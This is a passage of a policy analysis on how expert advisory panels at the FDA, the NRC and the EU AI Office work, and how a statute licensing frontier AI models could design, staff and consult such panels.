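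When Canen and Iaryczower simulated meetings with almost no deliberation, accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points in eight of the 15 committees. Halving the length of meetings also generally reduced accuracy. Replacing the members with government scientists or with people from top research institutions made less difference, though it often improved accuracy slightly.

The main weakness of these estimates is that the model infers whether a drug was good from what people said about it at the meeting, not from how it later performed. If misleading trial data had convinced every speaker, the model would count the panel's mistake as a correct recommendation. It therefore cannot detect the shared errors that matter most in AI licensing, such as a dangerous ability that every test missed.

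The model also counts each passage as new evidence, although speakers repeat themselves. The cancer committee's meetings averaged about 58 passages, and 58 typical passages about a good drug would move a member from even odds to more than 150,000 to one, which is surer than any real panel is. The votes followed the estimated beliefs only loosely. An increase of ten in the log-odds, enough to move someone from even odds to 22,000 to one, went with only about four percentage points more yes votes. And because the model uses one average starting belief for each committee instead of one for each product, it may attribute to the meeting what members had already learned from the briefing papers.

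The size of the gain from deliberation is thus uncertain. Another of their findings, which depends less on the full model, is that presenters' answers to questions were more informative than their prepared presentations and less favourable to approval. A company controls its slides but not what the panel asks, which is a good reason to let an AI panel question a developer's engineers in person instead of only reading the developer's file.

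### The aducanumab case

The best-known conflict between the FDA and a panel concerned aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 Biogen stopped two large trials because an interim analysis predicted that they would fail. The company later analysed fuller data and reported that patients on a high dose had declined 22% more slowly in one trial. The other trial showed no benefit.

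FDA officials then worked closely with Biogen on the application and wrote a joint briefing document with the company for the panel. One of the agency's statisticians disagreed with the document's favourable reading of the evidence. The panel met in November 2020. Its main question was whether the successful trial could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes.

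In June 2021 the FDA approved the drug on different grounds. Aducanumab clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's, and the agency judged that this was reasonably likely to slow the disease. A procedure called accelerated approval allows this if the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit. But officials had told the panel that they were not using amyloid in this way, so it had never voted on this argument. The FDA did not call it back to do so. Three members resigned within days of the approval. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim, later co-wrote the study of 409 meetings.

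Forrest and colleagues report that a congressional inquiry found the approval had followed an "atypical" and "substantially abbreviated review process", and that the agency and the company had collaborated inappropriately. Biogen first priced the drug at $56,000 a year and later halved the price. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, limited coverage to patients in clinical trials, and few people took the drug. Biogen dropped it in January 2024 to concentrate on a newer one, and ended the confirmatory trial before it produced a result.

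Nobody knows for certain whether the panel was right about aducanumab. Two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, have since modestly slowed decline in large trials, and panels unanimously supported both. Those results make the FDA's argument about amyloid look better than it did in 2021, but they do not show that aducanumab worked. The procedural failure is clearer, because the FDA changed its argument after the vote without letting its advisers examine the new one.

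Medicare limited the damage a wrongful approval could have done by refusing to cover the drug for most patients. An AI model whose developer publishes the weights would have no such second check.

### The retreat from panels in 2025

The number of meetings fell much further after the change of administration in January 2025. In April the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, dismissed most of the staff who knew how to run them, and the agency cancelled several scheduled meetings. It held 14 meetings of all kinds in 2025, down from 38 in 2024, according to *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings* (Lawrence, 2026).

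A narrower count by the investment bank Jefferies included seven meetings, and the FDA went against the vote after three of them, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The agency approved UroGen's Zusduri and GSK's Blenrep after negative votes, and refused Seikagaku's SI-6603 after a positive one. Jefferies put the rate of disagreement at 43%, compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024. This is weak evidence of a change, because three or more disagreements in seven meetings would occur about 9% of the time even if the underlying rate were still 16%. Zusduri also lost its vote by only five to four, and such a narrow majority is poor evidence of which side is right.

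In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then the FDA's head of drug evaluation, said the agency wanted to stop holding panels on individual drugs. He argued that these panels took an enormous amount of work and had become redundant, because the agency had begun to publish its letters refusing applications. He preferred to ask panels general questions, such as how to measure whether a Duchenne drug works.

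Former officials and academics disagreed. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, told KFF Health News that people inside the agency find it very useful to hear other experts before they decide. The bioethicist Holly Fernandez Lynch noted that panel members may ask questions that neither the company nor the FDA had thought of. Peter Lurie, a former associate commissioner, pointed out that a refusal letter comes after the agency has decided, while a panel can still affect the outcome. Refusal letters also don't cover the drugs that the FDA approves, so they can't help prevent wrongful approvals.

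Tidmarsh's idea of asking panels general questions has some merit for AI. Before any developer had an application at stake, a panel could decide which tests are good enough to show that a model cannot help with a biological weapon. But a panel that considered only general questions would not notice if a particular developer had run those tests badly.

Tidmarsh left the agency that autumn, but other officials shared his view. In March 2026 a senior FDA official, speaking anonymously, called committees "costly" and "slow" and complained that members did not do their homework. Uncertainty about whether panels would meet also cost at least one company money. Sydnexis told Lawrence that, at the FDA's request, it had spent millions preparing its eye drug for a panel in September 2025, before the agency cancelled the meeting. The FDA refused to approve the drug in October.

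Meanwhile, Commissioner Marty Makary held what he called expert panels. One, in July 2025, discussed the warning label he wanted to remove from hormone therapy for menopause. The speakers at these panels each gave a short talk, but they did not deliberate together or vote. Advisory committee members do both, and they serve for years after the agency screens them for conflicts of interest. Makary later said the decision to remove the warning was based on the July panel.

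Joseph Daval and Kesselheim argue that the FDA sought advice after deciding what to do, and that the panels may be illegal. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires public notice and open documents when an agency seeks advice from a group (Craven 2026, *Experts argue recent FDA expert panels may violate FACA requirements*). But a federal appeals court ruled in 1993 that the act covers people who advise as a group, not those who advise as individuals. The FDA never asked the panel for a joint recommendation, so it may have avoided the law. Genevieve Kanter, who studies the agency, doubts that anyone has enough to gain from suing to test this.

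### The return of panels in 2026

The FDA held its first committee meeting on a drug application since July 2025 on 30 April 2026. Vinay Prasad, the head of the agency's biologics centre and a sceptic about panels, left at about the same time, and Makary resigned in May. The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, brought back the routine use of committees, partly to review disputed decisions from Makary's time. *Moderna flu vaccine wins unanimous support from FDA panel* (Alvarado, 2026) reported that in June a panel unanimously supported a Moderna flu vaccine that the agency had at first declined to review.

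The FDA took longer to rebuild the committees than to schedule their meetings. Shortly before the deramiocel and RP1 votes, the committee responsible had four standing members, and the FDA could wait until two days beforehand to name the others, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms but to what end*. Twelve people voted on deramiocel, so at least eight of them were temporary unless the committee gained standing members before the vote. Members who join for one meeting have little time to read the file and no experience of how the committee handled earlier cases.

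In July, a panel narrowly recommended wider use of four peptides, unapproved drugs that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., favours. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, noted that there was little substantive evidence that the peptides were safe or beneficial. BioCentury's *Peptides, RP1 advisory committees will test FDA’s credibility* (2026) reported that seven of the panel's members had ties to peptide businesses. Holding more meetings does not produce independent advice if the agency can fill the seats with people who already agree with its leaders.

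At other meetings, panels gave the agency more than a yes or no. In September a panel supported a blood test that looks for many cancers at once, but its members warned that the test should not replace the screening that medical guidelines recommend (Kelly, 2026, *Grail multicancer detection test wins FDA advisers' backing*). An AI authority that can attach conditions to a licence would want this kind of advice.

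By the end of that month, the FDA (2026) was calling advisory committees a "cornerstone" of its work and recruiting members across the country. But that was Diamantas's policy, and on 30 November Kennedy announced that Sara Brenner would replace him. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) reports that some analysts expect the agency to have no permanent commissioner for the rest of Trump's term. In little more than a year, the FDA had almost given up panels on individual drugs and then restored them, and neither change required Congress to amend the law.

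### What an AI statute should fix

A statute that lets the authority choose when to consult a panel does little to protect it from its own mistakes, because an official who is confident and wrong will see no need for advice. The FDA's duty to consult a panel or explain why it did not has been too weak to stop officials from skipping panels. The duty applied throughout the 2010s, yet the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a panel fell from 59% in 2011 to 6% in 2021, according to figures cited by Forrest and colleagues.

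The law could instead list the applications that must go to a panel. Good candidates are the first model to pass a new threshold of computing power or dangerous ability, any application to publish a model's weights, and any case in which two testers disagree about a serious risk. A developer that reapplies after a negative vote should have to return to the panel with its new evidence. An authority that receives only a handful of major applications a year could send them all to a panel, since the FDA's drug committees held 18 meetings a year even in their least busy years before 2025.

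A requirement to consult a panel also needs a rule for empty seats. If the authority cannot license a model until a panel has met, an administrator can block every application by appointing nobody. If it can license without a panel, the administrator can avoid advice the same way. Congress could prevent both problems by letting an outside body, such as the National Academies, fill any seat left vacant for more than a few months.

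The statute should also set out the main question for the panel, in the same terms as the test for granting a licence. Under a test like the FRONTIER Act's, the panel would say whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk under the proposed conditions. Members should first give their own estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, so that the authority can tell an objection about the size of the risk from one about how much risk is acceptable. Staff, or any two or three panel members, could add questions. To avoid repeating the joint document on aducanumab, the staff and the developer should write separate briefing papers.

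When the authority disagrees with the panel, it should publish a reply to the panel's main objections and identify any evidence the panel did not see. If it relies on an argument the panel never considered, it should have to put that argument to the panel before granting the licence. This rule would have required a second panel meeting on aducanumab. Where a developer plans to publish a model's weights, a licence granted against the panel's advice could take effect only after 30 days, giving Congress or a court time to respond before copies spread.

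These duties work only if the authority must consult a panel in the cases that matter. If it could choose whether to call one, it could easily avoid having to answer objections in writing by not holding a meeting.

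## Standing expert committees with their own right to review

The law can also name a permanent committee and require the agency to hear it before deciding, so that officials cannot avoid advice by not asking for it. The main example is the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of part-time experts who review applications for nuclear power plants in the United States. Congress gave the committee this role in 1957, after the government had kept secret the committee's doubts about one reactor.

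### Fermi 1 and the withheld report

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), both promoted nuclear power and licensed it. It set up its first reactor safety committee in 1947, under the physicist Edward Teller. In 1953 it merged that committee with another to form the present committee. No law required the AEC to consult the committee or to publish its reports.

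In January 1956 a group of utilities applied to build Fermi 1 about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. It would be a fast breeder reactor, which produces more fuel than it uses, and would be cooled by liquid sodium. The committee told the AEC that it lacked enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. It also doubted that the applicants could settle the matter on their planned schedule, and recommended more experiments.

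Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve (2026), in *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing*, recount what happened to this report. Thomas Murray, one of the AEC's commissioners, told the congressional committee that oversaw the agency about it. The AEC offered to show Congress the report only in confidence, a condition the committee refused, and would not give it to Michigan's governor at all. On 2 August 1956 the commissioners voted three to one to permit construction, with Murray voting against.

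The AEC could defend the permit on the grounds that the company had agreed to carry out tests and would still need an operating licence, which it could not get until it had resolved the safety concerns. Labour unions challenged the permit and eventually lost in the Supreme Court. The Court's opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, describes the committee's report as "at best noncommittal" about the reactor's probable safety, so the experts had not clearly advised a refusal. But people living near the site could not read the experts' doubts, so they could not judge whether the AEC had answered them.

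Part of the reactor's fuel melted on 5 October 1966, after a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant. The accident did not harm the public and is weak evidence that the doubts of 1956 were right. The committee had reviewed the plant again before startup, as its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) records, and did not foresee the blockage either.

In 1957, long before the accident, Congress required the committee to review every application for a commercial reactor or a testing facility, and made the committee's reports public unless they contained classified information. The AEC had objected that experts would be less candid if the public could read their advice. An insurance executive worried that fewer people would agree to serve. Congressional staff replied that it was unreasonable to think experts would change their findings just because the public could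 read them.

### How the committee works

The NRC's commissioners appoint up to 15 members to the committee for four-year terms, and the committee reports to the commissioners, not to the agency's staff. Members may work up to 130 days a year. In fiscal year 2023, the committee had 12 members and the equivalent of 23 full-time staff, held ten full meetings and 47 subcommittee meetings, and issued 22 reports.

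When a company applies to build a reactor, the NRC's staff first write a draft safety evaluation. A subcommittee may question the staff and the company about it, sometimes over many meetings. The full committee then meets and publishes its conclusions in a letter. If the letter recommends changes, the staff publish a reply saying what they will do or why they disagree, and the commissioners settle any remaining dispute. Because the letter is public, the commissioners can't hide the committee's advice, but they can license a reactor against it.

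Over four recent fiscal years, 55% of the committee's meetings were fully open to the public, 38% had an open part followed by a closed one, and 7% were closed. An AI committee could copy the mixed format, discussing a developer's safeguards in public and the details of dangerous test results in private.

The committee reported that the NRC had adopted or would adopt about 85% of its 2023 recommendations in full, and the rest in part. Like concordance, this figure doesn't show whether the advice was right. It also doesn't distinguish important changes from minor ones, and a committee can raise it by asking only for what the staff will accept.

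### Safety decisions that it changed

Some of the committee's early reviews changed plant designs. In 1959 it would not endorse the safety of a reactor planned for Piqua, Ohio, without a stronger containment system, and the company agreed to build one. In 1964, while reviewing the Connecticut Yankee plant, it pointed out that pressure could eject a control rod, which slows the chain reaction. Designers of large reactors then made changes to prevent this. Two years later the committee observed that the industry had paid too little attention to emergency planning, and the government eventually set minimum requirements for emergency plans.

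Until the mid-1960s the AEC relied on the containment building, the heavy shell around a reactor, to hold in radioactive material even after a severe accident. In 1966 the committee reviewed two large plants, Dresden 3 in Illinois and Indian Point 2 in New York, and concluded that a melted core of that size could break through the containment. It pressed for better emergency cooling to keep the core from melting. It also drafted a general letter about the problem, but held it back when the AEC offered to appoint a task force. In 1967 the task force accepted that the containment could fail if the emergency cooling did, and regulators came to depend much more on the cooling systems. David Okrent, a committee member during the dispute, describes it in his history *Nuclear Reactor Safety* (1981).

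The committee changed how regulators thought about the worst accidents, but its members let the AEC persuade them not to send a warning they had the right to send.

Nobody knows how many of these problems the staff would have found alone. Bowen and colleagues credit the committee with the improvements, but one of them, Richard Meserve, is a former chairman of the NRC and may be inclined to favor its procedures. The committee may also have unrecorded effects, since staff who expect experts to question a draft in public have a reason to write it more carefully. Still, most of the clearest examples are about 60 years old, and Bowen and colleagues concede that today's reviews are less dramatic and have less impact than the Fermi 1 case.

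NuScale's small reactor is a more recent test. The company applied for design certification in December 2016. Between 2016 and 2020 the committee discussed the reactor at 40 full and subcommittee meetings and wrote 27 reports on it. One of the committee's concerns involved boron, which operators dissolve in the cooling water to slow the chain reaction. In some accidents the water could boil and condense again without its boron. If this diluted water flowed back into the core, the chain reaction could restart.

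On 29 July 2020 the committee concluded that NuScale could build and operate the reactor without undue risk, but it listed several issues that might still matter for safety and asked to examine them again. NuScale later applied for approval of a version with 77 megawatts per module instead of 50. The company had changed the design to deal with the boron problem, among others. The committee recommended approval on 21 May 2025, and the NRC approved the design that month.

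This case is fairly good evidence that the committee influenced a design, because the committee raised the issues in writing before the changes were made. It also shows an advantage of a permanent body, since the committee could check five years later whether the company had dealt with its concerns. Temporary members, who fill many seats on drug panels, rarely get that chance.

### When a second review repeats the first

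Complaints that the committee's reviews were repetitive began soon after it gained its legal role. In 1961 congressional staff found that companies had to satisfy the AEC and then present the same material to the committee, even for small changes to a plant. Congress responded in 1962 by letting the AEC decide whether the committee should review changes to existing licences. More recently the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby group, has called the reviews "often redundant" and of "low safety value".

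The NRC's records partly support the complaint. Since 2000 the agency has issued six early site permits, which approve a location before a company builds there. The committee recommended a change to only one, for Grand Gulf in Mississippi, where it asked the staff to be more explicit about explosions from transport accidents on the river. In its reviews of licences to build and operate plants, the committee made many recommendations on Vogtle, the first project to use Westinghouse's AP1000 design, but none on William States Lee, the fourth AP1000 project to get a licence.

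A review that leads to no changes may still confirm that the staff were right. But the contrast between Vogtle and William States Lee suggests that outside experts contribute most when a design is new. Bowen and colleagues also argue that the staff check an application against the rules part by part, while the committee considers how the whole plant would behave. If so, the committee is more likely than a second team of rule-checkers to catch mistakes the staff miss.

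New frontier models are more like the first AP1000 than the fourth, since each may have abilities that earlier models lacked. Minor updates are harder to classify. In 1962 the committee's chairman, Frank Gifford, told Congress that he did not want to review every nut and bolt, but that nobody could yet reliably judge how even fairly small changes would affect a reactor's safety. An AI authority might face the same difficulty when a developer gives an approved model a new tool or extra training.

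### Executive Order 14300 and what followed

President Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025 to speed up the licensing of reactors. Its opening section, excerpted in George Mason University's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Executive Order 14300* (2025), justifies this by the country's need for abundant energy, including for AI. Trump told the NRC to reduce the committee's personnel and functions to the legal minimum. According to the text in the Federal Register (2025), the committee was to focus its reviews of licensing issues on those that are "truly novel". The order does not specify who decides whether an issue is novel.

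The first effects were on operating licence renewals for old plants. The NRC's own regulations required it to send every renewal application to the committee, which had reviewed all 89 renewals that the staff had approved by July 2025. That summer the agency exempted two plants, Perry in Ohio and Clinton in Illinois, from this requirement, citing the executive order. Bowen and colleagues consider it bad practice for a regulator to keep exempting itself from its own rules, but they agree that most renewals no longer need automatic review because renewals seldom raise anything new.

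The committee continued its work in September 2025 with a public meeting on restarting the Palisades plant in Michigan, where local people called in with concerns about cracked steam generator tubes. It found the restart plan sound but advised the staff on the cracking and said it would monitor the plant. The following spring the NRC began looking for someone to replace a departing member, according to *Request to Solicit for the Appointment of a New Member* (Bailey, 2026). The committee also continued to review new reactors, though more narrowly. For a plant at Long Mott in Texas, the NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation* (2026) records that the committee examined the "unique, novel, and noteworthy" topics and reported on 16 October 2026.

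In November 2026 the NRC moved to write the narrower role into its regulations. The new rule will take effect on 1 February 2027 unless the agency receives significant objections by 17 December. An investment newsletter by Gayed (2026), *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*, describes the main changes:

- The committee will no longer automatically review licence renewals, of which the NRC expects 85.
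- It will need the commissioners' approval to begin general safety studies of its own.
- Its reports must leave out subjects such as physical security and emergency planning outside the plant.

According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), NRC Chairman Ho Nieh defended the rule as a way to focus expertise "where it matters most", and the committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supported it. Halnon's support is some evidence in the rule's favor, but the commissioners who issued the rule also appoint the committee's members.

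Dropping routine renewals is the easiest of these changes to defend. Limiting general studies is riskier, because the committee would need permission for them from the agency it is supposed to check. The restriction on subjects could also have prevented one of the committee's early successes, its 1966 criticism of emergency planning.

The order and the new rule have cut back duties that the NRC had given the committee, but the committee must still review new reactors because Congress wrote that duty into the Atomic Energy Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* (2026), a bill from Representative Diana Harshbarger, would instead let the NRC decide which applications the committee reviews. Her office argues that this would free the committee from "duplicative and settled matters". The committee could still recommend issues for further review, but the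 commissioners would not have to agree.

### The European Union's scientific panel

The European Union's AI Act created a scientific panel of up to 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The experts have a right to issue warnings, but they have no role in licensing decisions because the EU does not require developers to have a licence to release a model.

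The European Commission invited applications in June 2025 and announced the panel's 60 members on 1 June 2026. They serve renewable two-year terms. The panel must include one to three experts from each EU country and each non-EU country in the European Economic Area, and at least 80% of its members must come from Europe. While they serve, members may not be employees or contractors of an AI model provider, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. They also publish their financial and other interests.

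The panel's strongest power is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a particular model. The panel can issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or if the model seems to meet the Act's conditions for "systemic risk". That category brings extra safety duties and normally covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that an alert needs a simple majority and must include the relevant facts and a justification.

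After an alert, the AI Office may demand information from the developer, test the model and ask for safety measures. The European Commission may also classify the model as a systemic risk. The Act does not require any of these steps, so the Office could read an alert and take no action. The July 2026 overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu mentions no alerts, but the panel had then existed for only five weeks.

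A majority may be too high a threshold for a warning. Suppose each of the 60 experts independently has a 30% chance of recognising a danger. Before they discuss it, the chance that at least 31 of them recognise it is less than one in a thousand, while the chance that at least 20 do is about one in three. Those who recognise it may persuade the rest, but groups are often bad at using what only some of their members know. A false alarm leads the AI Office to investigate unnecessarily, which does much less harm than refusing a good model, so an alert should need fewer votes than a refusal.

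The EU sets a lower threshold for requesting evidence. A third of the panel's members can ask the European Commission to demand documents from a developer. But the AI Office may turn the request down, so the experts may lack the information they need to decide whether to issue an alert.

### Who controls whether a committee speaks

All the bodies in the table give advice that the agency can reject. The important difference is who can prevent them from giving it.

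| Body | Who decides whether it considers a case | What the agency must do with its advice |
|---|---|---|
| US drug panels | The agency | Consider it, but free to decide either way |
| US reactor committee, new reactors | Congress, by requiring a review of every application | Publish the report; staff answer its recommendations |
| US reactor committee, licence renewals under the 2026 rule | The NRC's commissioners | The same, if they ask for a review |
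| EU scientific panel, qualified alerts | A majority of the panel | No duty to act on the alert |

Requiring a review of everything ensures the committee is heard but wastes time on routine cases. Letting the agency choose saves that time, but officials can then skip the review, as they often have at the FDA. Staff who don't want experts to examine their work can also advise the commissioners that a review is unnecessary.

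A third option is to let the committee decide which cases to skip. William Kennedy, a lawyer for General Electric, proposed this to Congress in 1962, reasoning that the committee might not be an effective check on the staff if the staff chose which cases it could skip. The Kemeny inquiry made a similar recommendation after Three Mile Island, and Bowen and colleagues favour it today. One objection is that a committee might expand its own work to the detriment of applicants. It is somewhat reassuring that in 1975 the committee's members unanimously supported a bill that would have let them decline cases.

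For an AI authority, this option looks better than the other two. The law could send every new frontier model to the committee, which could decline a full review by publishing a short letter with its reasons. The law should also set a minimum number of members to guard against empty seats, whereas the Atomic Energy Act sets only a maximum.

A committee also needs its own access to evidence. In 1960 the AEC's staff proposed that the reactor committee get most of its information from them, which would have made the committee more likely to repeat their mistakes. The committee has sometimes considered evidence from outside the staff. When it reviewed the AP1000, it examined a technical concern that an academic at Duke University had raised, and concluded that Westinghouse's figures were conservative enough. An AI committee should also be able to hear from outside researchers without the authority's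 permission.

The 1957 law makes reports on reactors public unless they are classified. That exception would matter more for AI than it has for reactors, because a report on a model's dangerous abilities might have to be secret. An authority could then license the model and keep the experts' objections hidden, much as the AEC did with Fermi 1. Congress could prevent this by requiring the authority to publish at least the expert committee's conclusion, and to give its congressional oversight committees the full report before the licence takes effect.

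## Choosing panel members and taking their votes

A panel of 15 experts can give an authority 15 independent judgements or close to one, depending on who sits on it and when members learn each other's views. Canen and Iaryczower estimate that discussion makes drug panels more accurate, so it is worth having. But it is hard to let members share facts without copying each other's conclusions.

### From voting in turn to voting at once

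Until 2007, members of the FDA's panels voted aloud, one after another, and explained their votes. The chair chose who went first. When a panel considered the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, the chair called first on a Dr. Katona, who admitted hoping that someone else would have to start.

Since August 2007, members of FDA advisory committees have voted at the same time, at first by raising their hands and later by pressing buttons, and have explained their votes only after the count. Urfalino and Costa (2010), in *Public and Oral Voting in FDAs' Advisory Committees*, trace the change to the controversy over Vioxx, which its maker, Merck, withdrew in 2004. In February 2005, a panel of 32 narrowly supported letting Vioxx return to the market, and ten of its members turned out to have financial ties to drug companies. Critics already suspected that panel members followed each other's votes, to the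 companies' benefit. Urfalino and Costa collected 38 votes taken under the old system, of which 17 were unanimous.

The FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) gives the agency's reasons for having members vote simultaneously. Later voters might follow earlier ones, perhaps without noticing, especially in front of a passionate audience. Remarks during the vote could also change what the question meant. If one member says "yes, provided the company restricts sales", the next may be answering a different question.

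A secret ballot would also stop members from copying each other's votes, but the FDA rejected the idea because it wanted to know which expert held which opinion. Secrecy would protect members from outside pressure but make it harder to notice that someone had voted in line with their financial interests.

### How often experts followed earlier votes

A panel can make more mistakes when its members follow earlier votes, even if doing so is sensible for each member. Suppose half of all applications deserve a licence, each member reads a file correctly 80% of the time, and the first two both vote to approve. A third member with an unfavourable reading then has two favourable readings against one, so the odds are 4 to 1 that the application deserves a licence, and the member votes to approve. Every later member is in the same position and approves whatever their own reading, so their votes add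 no information. If all 15 members reason this way, the majority is wrong in 5.9% of cases, about as often as a panel of five voting independently, compared with 0.4% if all 15 vote independently.

*Do Expert Panelists Herd?* (Newham and Midjord, 2019) estimates that only about 9% of the votes that panel members cast in turn were herd votes, meaning that the member would have voted differently without seeing the earlier votes. It also estimates that about half of panelists would vote against their own assessment if earlier votes pointed the other way, but earlier votes often agree with a member's own view or are too evenly split to outweigh it. On a panel of 15, 9% is one or two votes.

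These estimates come from a statistical model of 10,466 votes on 813 questions between 1996 and 2014. In the model, each member forms a private assessment and then either votes on that assessment alone or also considers earlier votes. Newham and Midjord used the exact order of the votes before 2007 to estimate how many members considered earlier votes, and the votes after 2007 to estimate how far members agreed when they could not copy each other.

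Herds formed in both directions, and few of them were wrong. Newham and Midjord attribute the advantage of voting simultaneously to avoiding those few. The advantage was larger when members had less precise information, as they would with an AI model whose abilities nobody had seen before. However, the accuracy comparison comes from simulations, not from how the drugs later performed.

### Whether the discussion changed too

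*Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups*, a later study in *Management Science*, covers 563 meetings on drugs and medical devices from 1999 to 2016. It also tracks which of the approved drugs later had problems. The table combines its figures with Newham and Midjord's. A boxed warning is the FDA's strongest safety warning on a drug's label.

| Measure | Voting in turn | Voting at once |
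|---|---|---|
| Unanimous votes, Newham and Midjord | 48% | 29% |
| Unanimous votes, *Management Science* | 45% | 26% |
| Share of questions that speakers put to panel members by name | 8.0% | 9.9% |
| Approved drugs later withdrawn over safety or effectiveness | 6 of 70 (8.6%) | 5 of 145 (3.4%) |
| Drugs approved without a boxed warning that later needed one | 14 of 43 (32.6%) | 6 of 68 (8.8%) |

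The researchers measured how wide-ranging each discussion was using software that maps words as points in space, with similar meanings close together. After the change, the words in a typical meeting were more spread out, and members spoke for more equal amounts of time. Their explanation is that members who expect to hear colleagues vote can wait for that information, while those who don't have to ask questions beforehand.

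After adjusting for differences between meetings, the researchers found that the chance of a unanimous vote fell from 45% to 32%. They attribute 52.5% of this fall to wider discussion. The rest, which would include any herding, was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

The two studies agree that unanimity fell sharply and that panel members should vote simultaneously, but they disagree about why this helps. Newham and Midjord's model assumes that members were equally well informed under both procedures. If members also learned more from each other after 2007, some of that change may be counted as an end to herding, and 9% could be too high. The *Management Science* result is still consistent with a good deal of herding, since the estimate for the remaining effect was nearly half of the total. The spread of words is also an indirect measure of information, and a difficult drug could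 produce both a wider discussion and a split vote. Both explanations are probably partly right.

If simultaneous voting helps partly by improving discussion, members need to know before they start talking that they will vote that way. They should also answer every question before seeing any results, because a vote on safety reveals a lot about how colleagues will vote on approval.

The evidence that recommendations improved is encouraging but not conclusive. Panels did not become stricter, since they supported 67% of drugs before the change and 72% after it. But every panel changed at the same time, so there was no comparison group, and the FDA tightened its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period. The drop in withdrawals could be chance because only 11 drugs left the market, but the drop in new boxed warnings remained significant after the researchers allowed for the shorter time that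 newer drugs had been on sale. They could not measure wrongful refusals because drugs that panels oppose rarely reach patients.

### What ties to companies do to votes

Simultaneous voting does not reduce the biases that members bring with them. The largest study of these biases is Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014), which examined 15,739 votes by 1,379 members of drug panels between 1997 and 2011.

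Members with financial ties only to the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. Members who served on advisory boards for that company alone had 4.97 times the odds. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of supporting a drug, a member with ties only to its maker would have a 60% chance, and a member who served on advisory boards for that maker alone would have an 83% chance. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no clear bias.

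Doctors who already think well of a company's drugs are more likely to join its advisory board, so the money may not explain the whole difference in votes. Two earlier studies, one commissioned by the FDA in 2009, had found no significant link between financial ties and votes. Pham-Kanter had far more data, according to The Milbank Quarterly's *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (2016). On average, half of a committee's meetings included at least one member with a financial conflict.

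Removing members with conflicts of interest can make a panel worse. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (2019) reports that after Congress in effect excluded them from drug panels, the average member's expertise fell sharply and votes for approval rose, which Congress had not intended. The study also found that members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition were slightly more likely to support approval, while those with conflicts under a broader definition were less likely to.

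Ties may bring skill as well as bias, because companies hire people who know the subject. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016), a conference abstract, proposes estimating each member's skill and bias from their votes, qualifications, publications and income from industry, and then predicting the effects of different conflict rules. It gives no estimates. Other evidence on skill is indirect. In the *Management Science* study, panels with larger conflicts had more wide-ranging discussions, which suggests that these members knew things others did not. But Newham and Midjord found that members with conflict waivers were more likely to follow earlier votes.

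Pham-Kanter's figures give a rough idea of which ties an authority could tolerate. Suppose an expert would judge 85% of applications correctly without ties, and that ties change the odds of a favourable vote as much as they did on drug panels. With an ordinary tie to the applicant, the expert would wrongly support 21% of dangerous models, about the same as an untied member with 80% accuracy. With a seat on the applicant's advisory board, the expert would wrongly support 47%, close to the 50% expected from voting at random.

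### Members who join for one meeting

The FDA relies heavily on temporary members, who filled half of the voting seats at 88 meetings on drugs, according to Chaudhry, Zhang and colleagues (2024) in *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021*.

A majority of the temporary members agreed with the FDA's later decision in 87.5% of cases, and a majority of the permanent members in 80.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. When they disagreed with the agency, temporary members favoured keeping the drug available or avoiding a new safety warning in 9 of 11 cases, compared with 10 of 17 for permanent members. Chaudhry and colleagues report this contrast as statistically significant, but it rests on only 23 meetings, and the FDA, rather than the members, may have been wrong.

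Newham and Midjord's results are a stronger reason for caution. They estimate that 55% of temporary members took earlier votes into account, compared with 38% of regular members, and that regular members had the most accurate information. Simultaneous voting prevents members from copying votes, but temporary members may still defer to regular members during the discussion. An AI panel could use temporary members for specialised subjects, such as virology, while giving regular members most of the votes.

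### Choosing experts for an AI panel

The drug results apply only partly to AI, where much of the relevant expertise is in a few companies. If an authority excluded everyone who had ever worked for a developer, it would lose many of the people who know how developers run their tests and where those tests tend to fail. A better rule would exclude current employees of any developer and anyone with a financial stake in the applicant, but allow former employees without such a stake.

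Many former employees of AI companies have a financial interest in their old employer, because these companies pay their staff partly in shares. Those who own shares in a private company may be unable to sell them when they like, so the authority might have to bar them from that company's cases. It should also ask about agreements that limit what they can say. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, and they risked losing vested equity if they refused.

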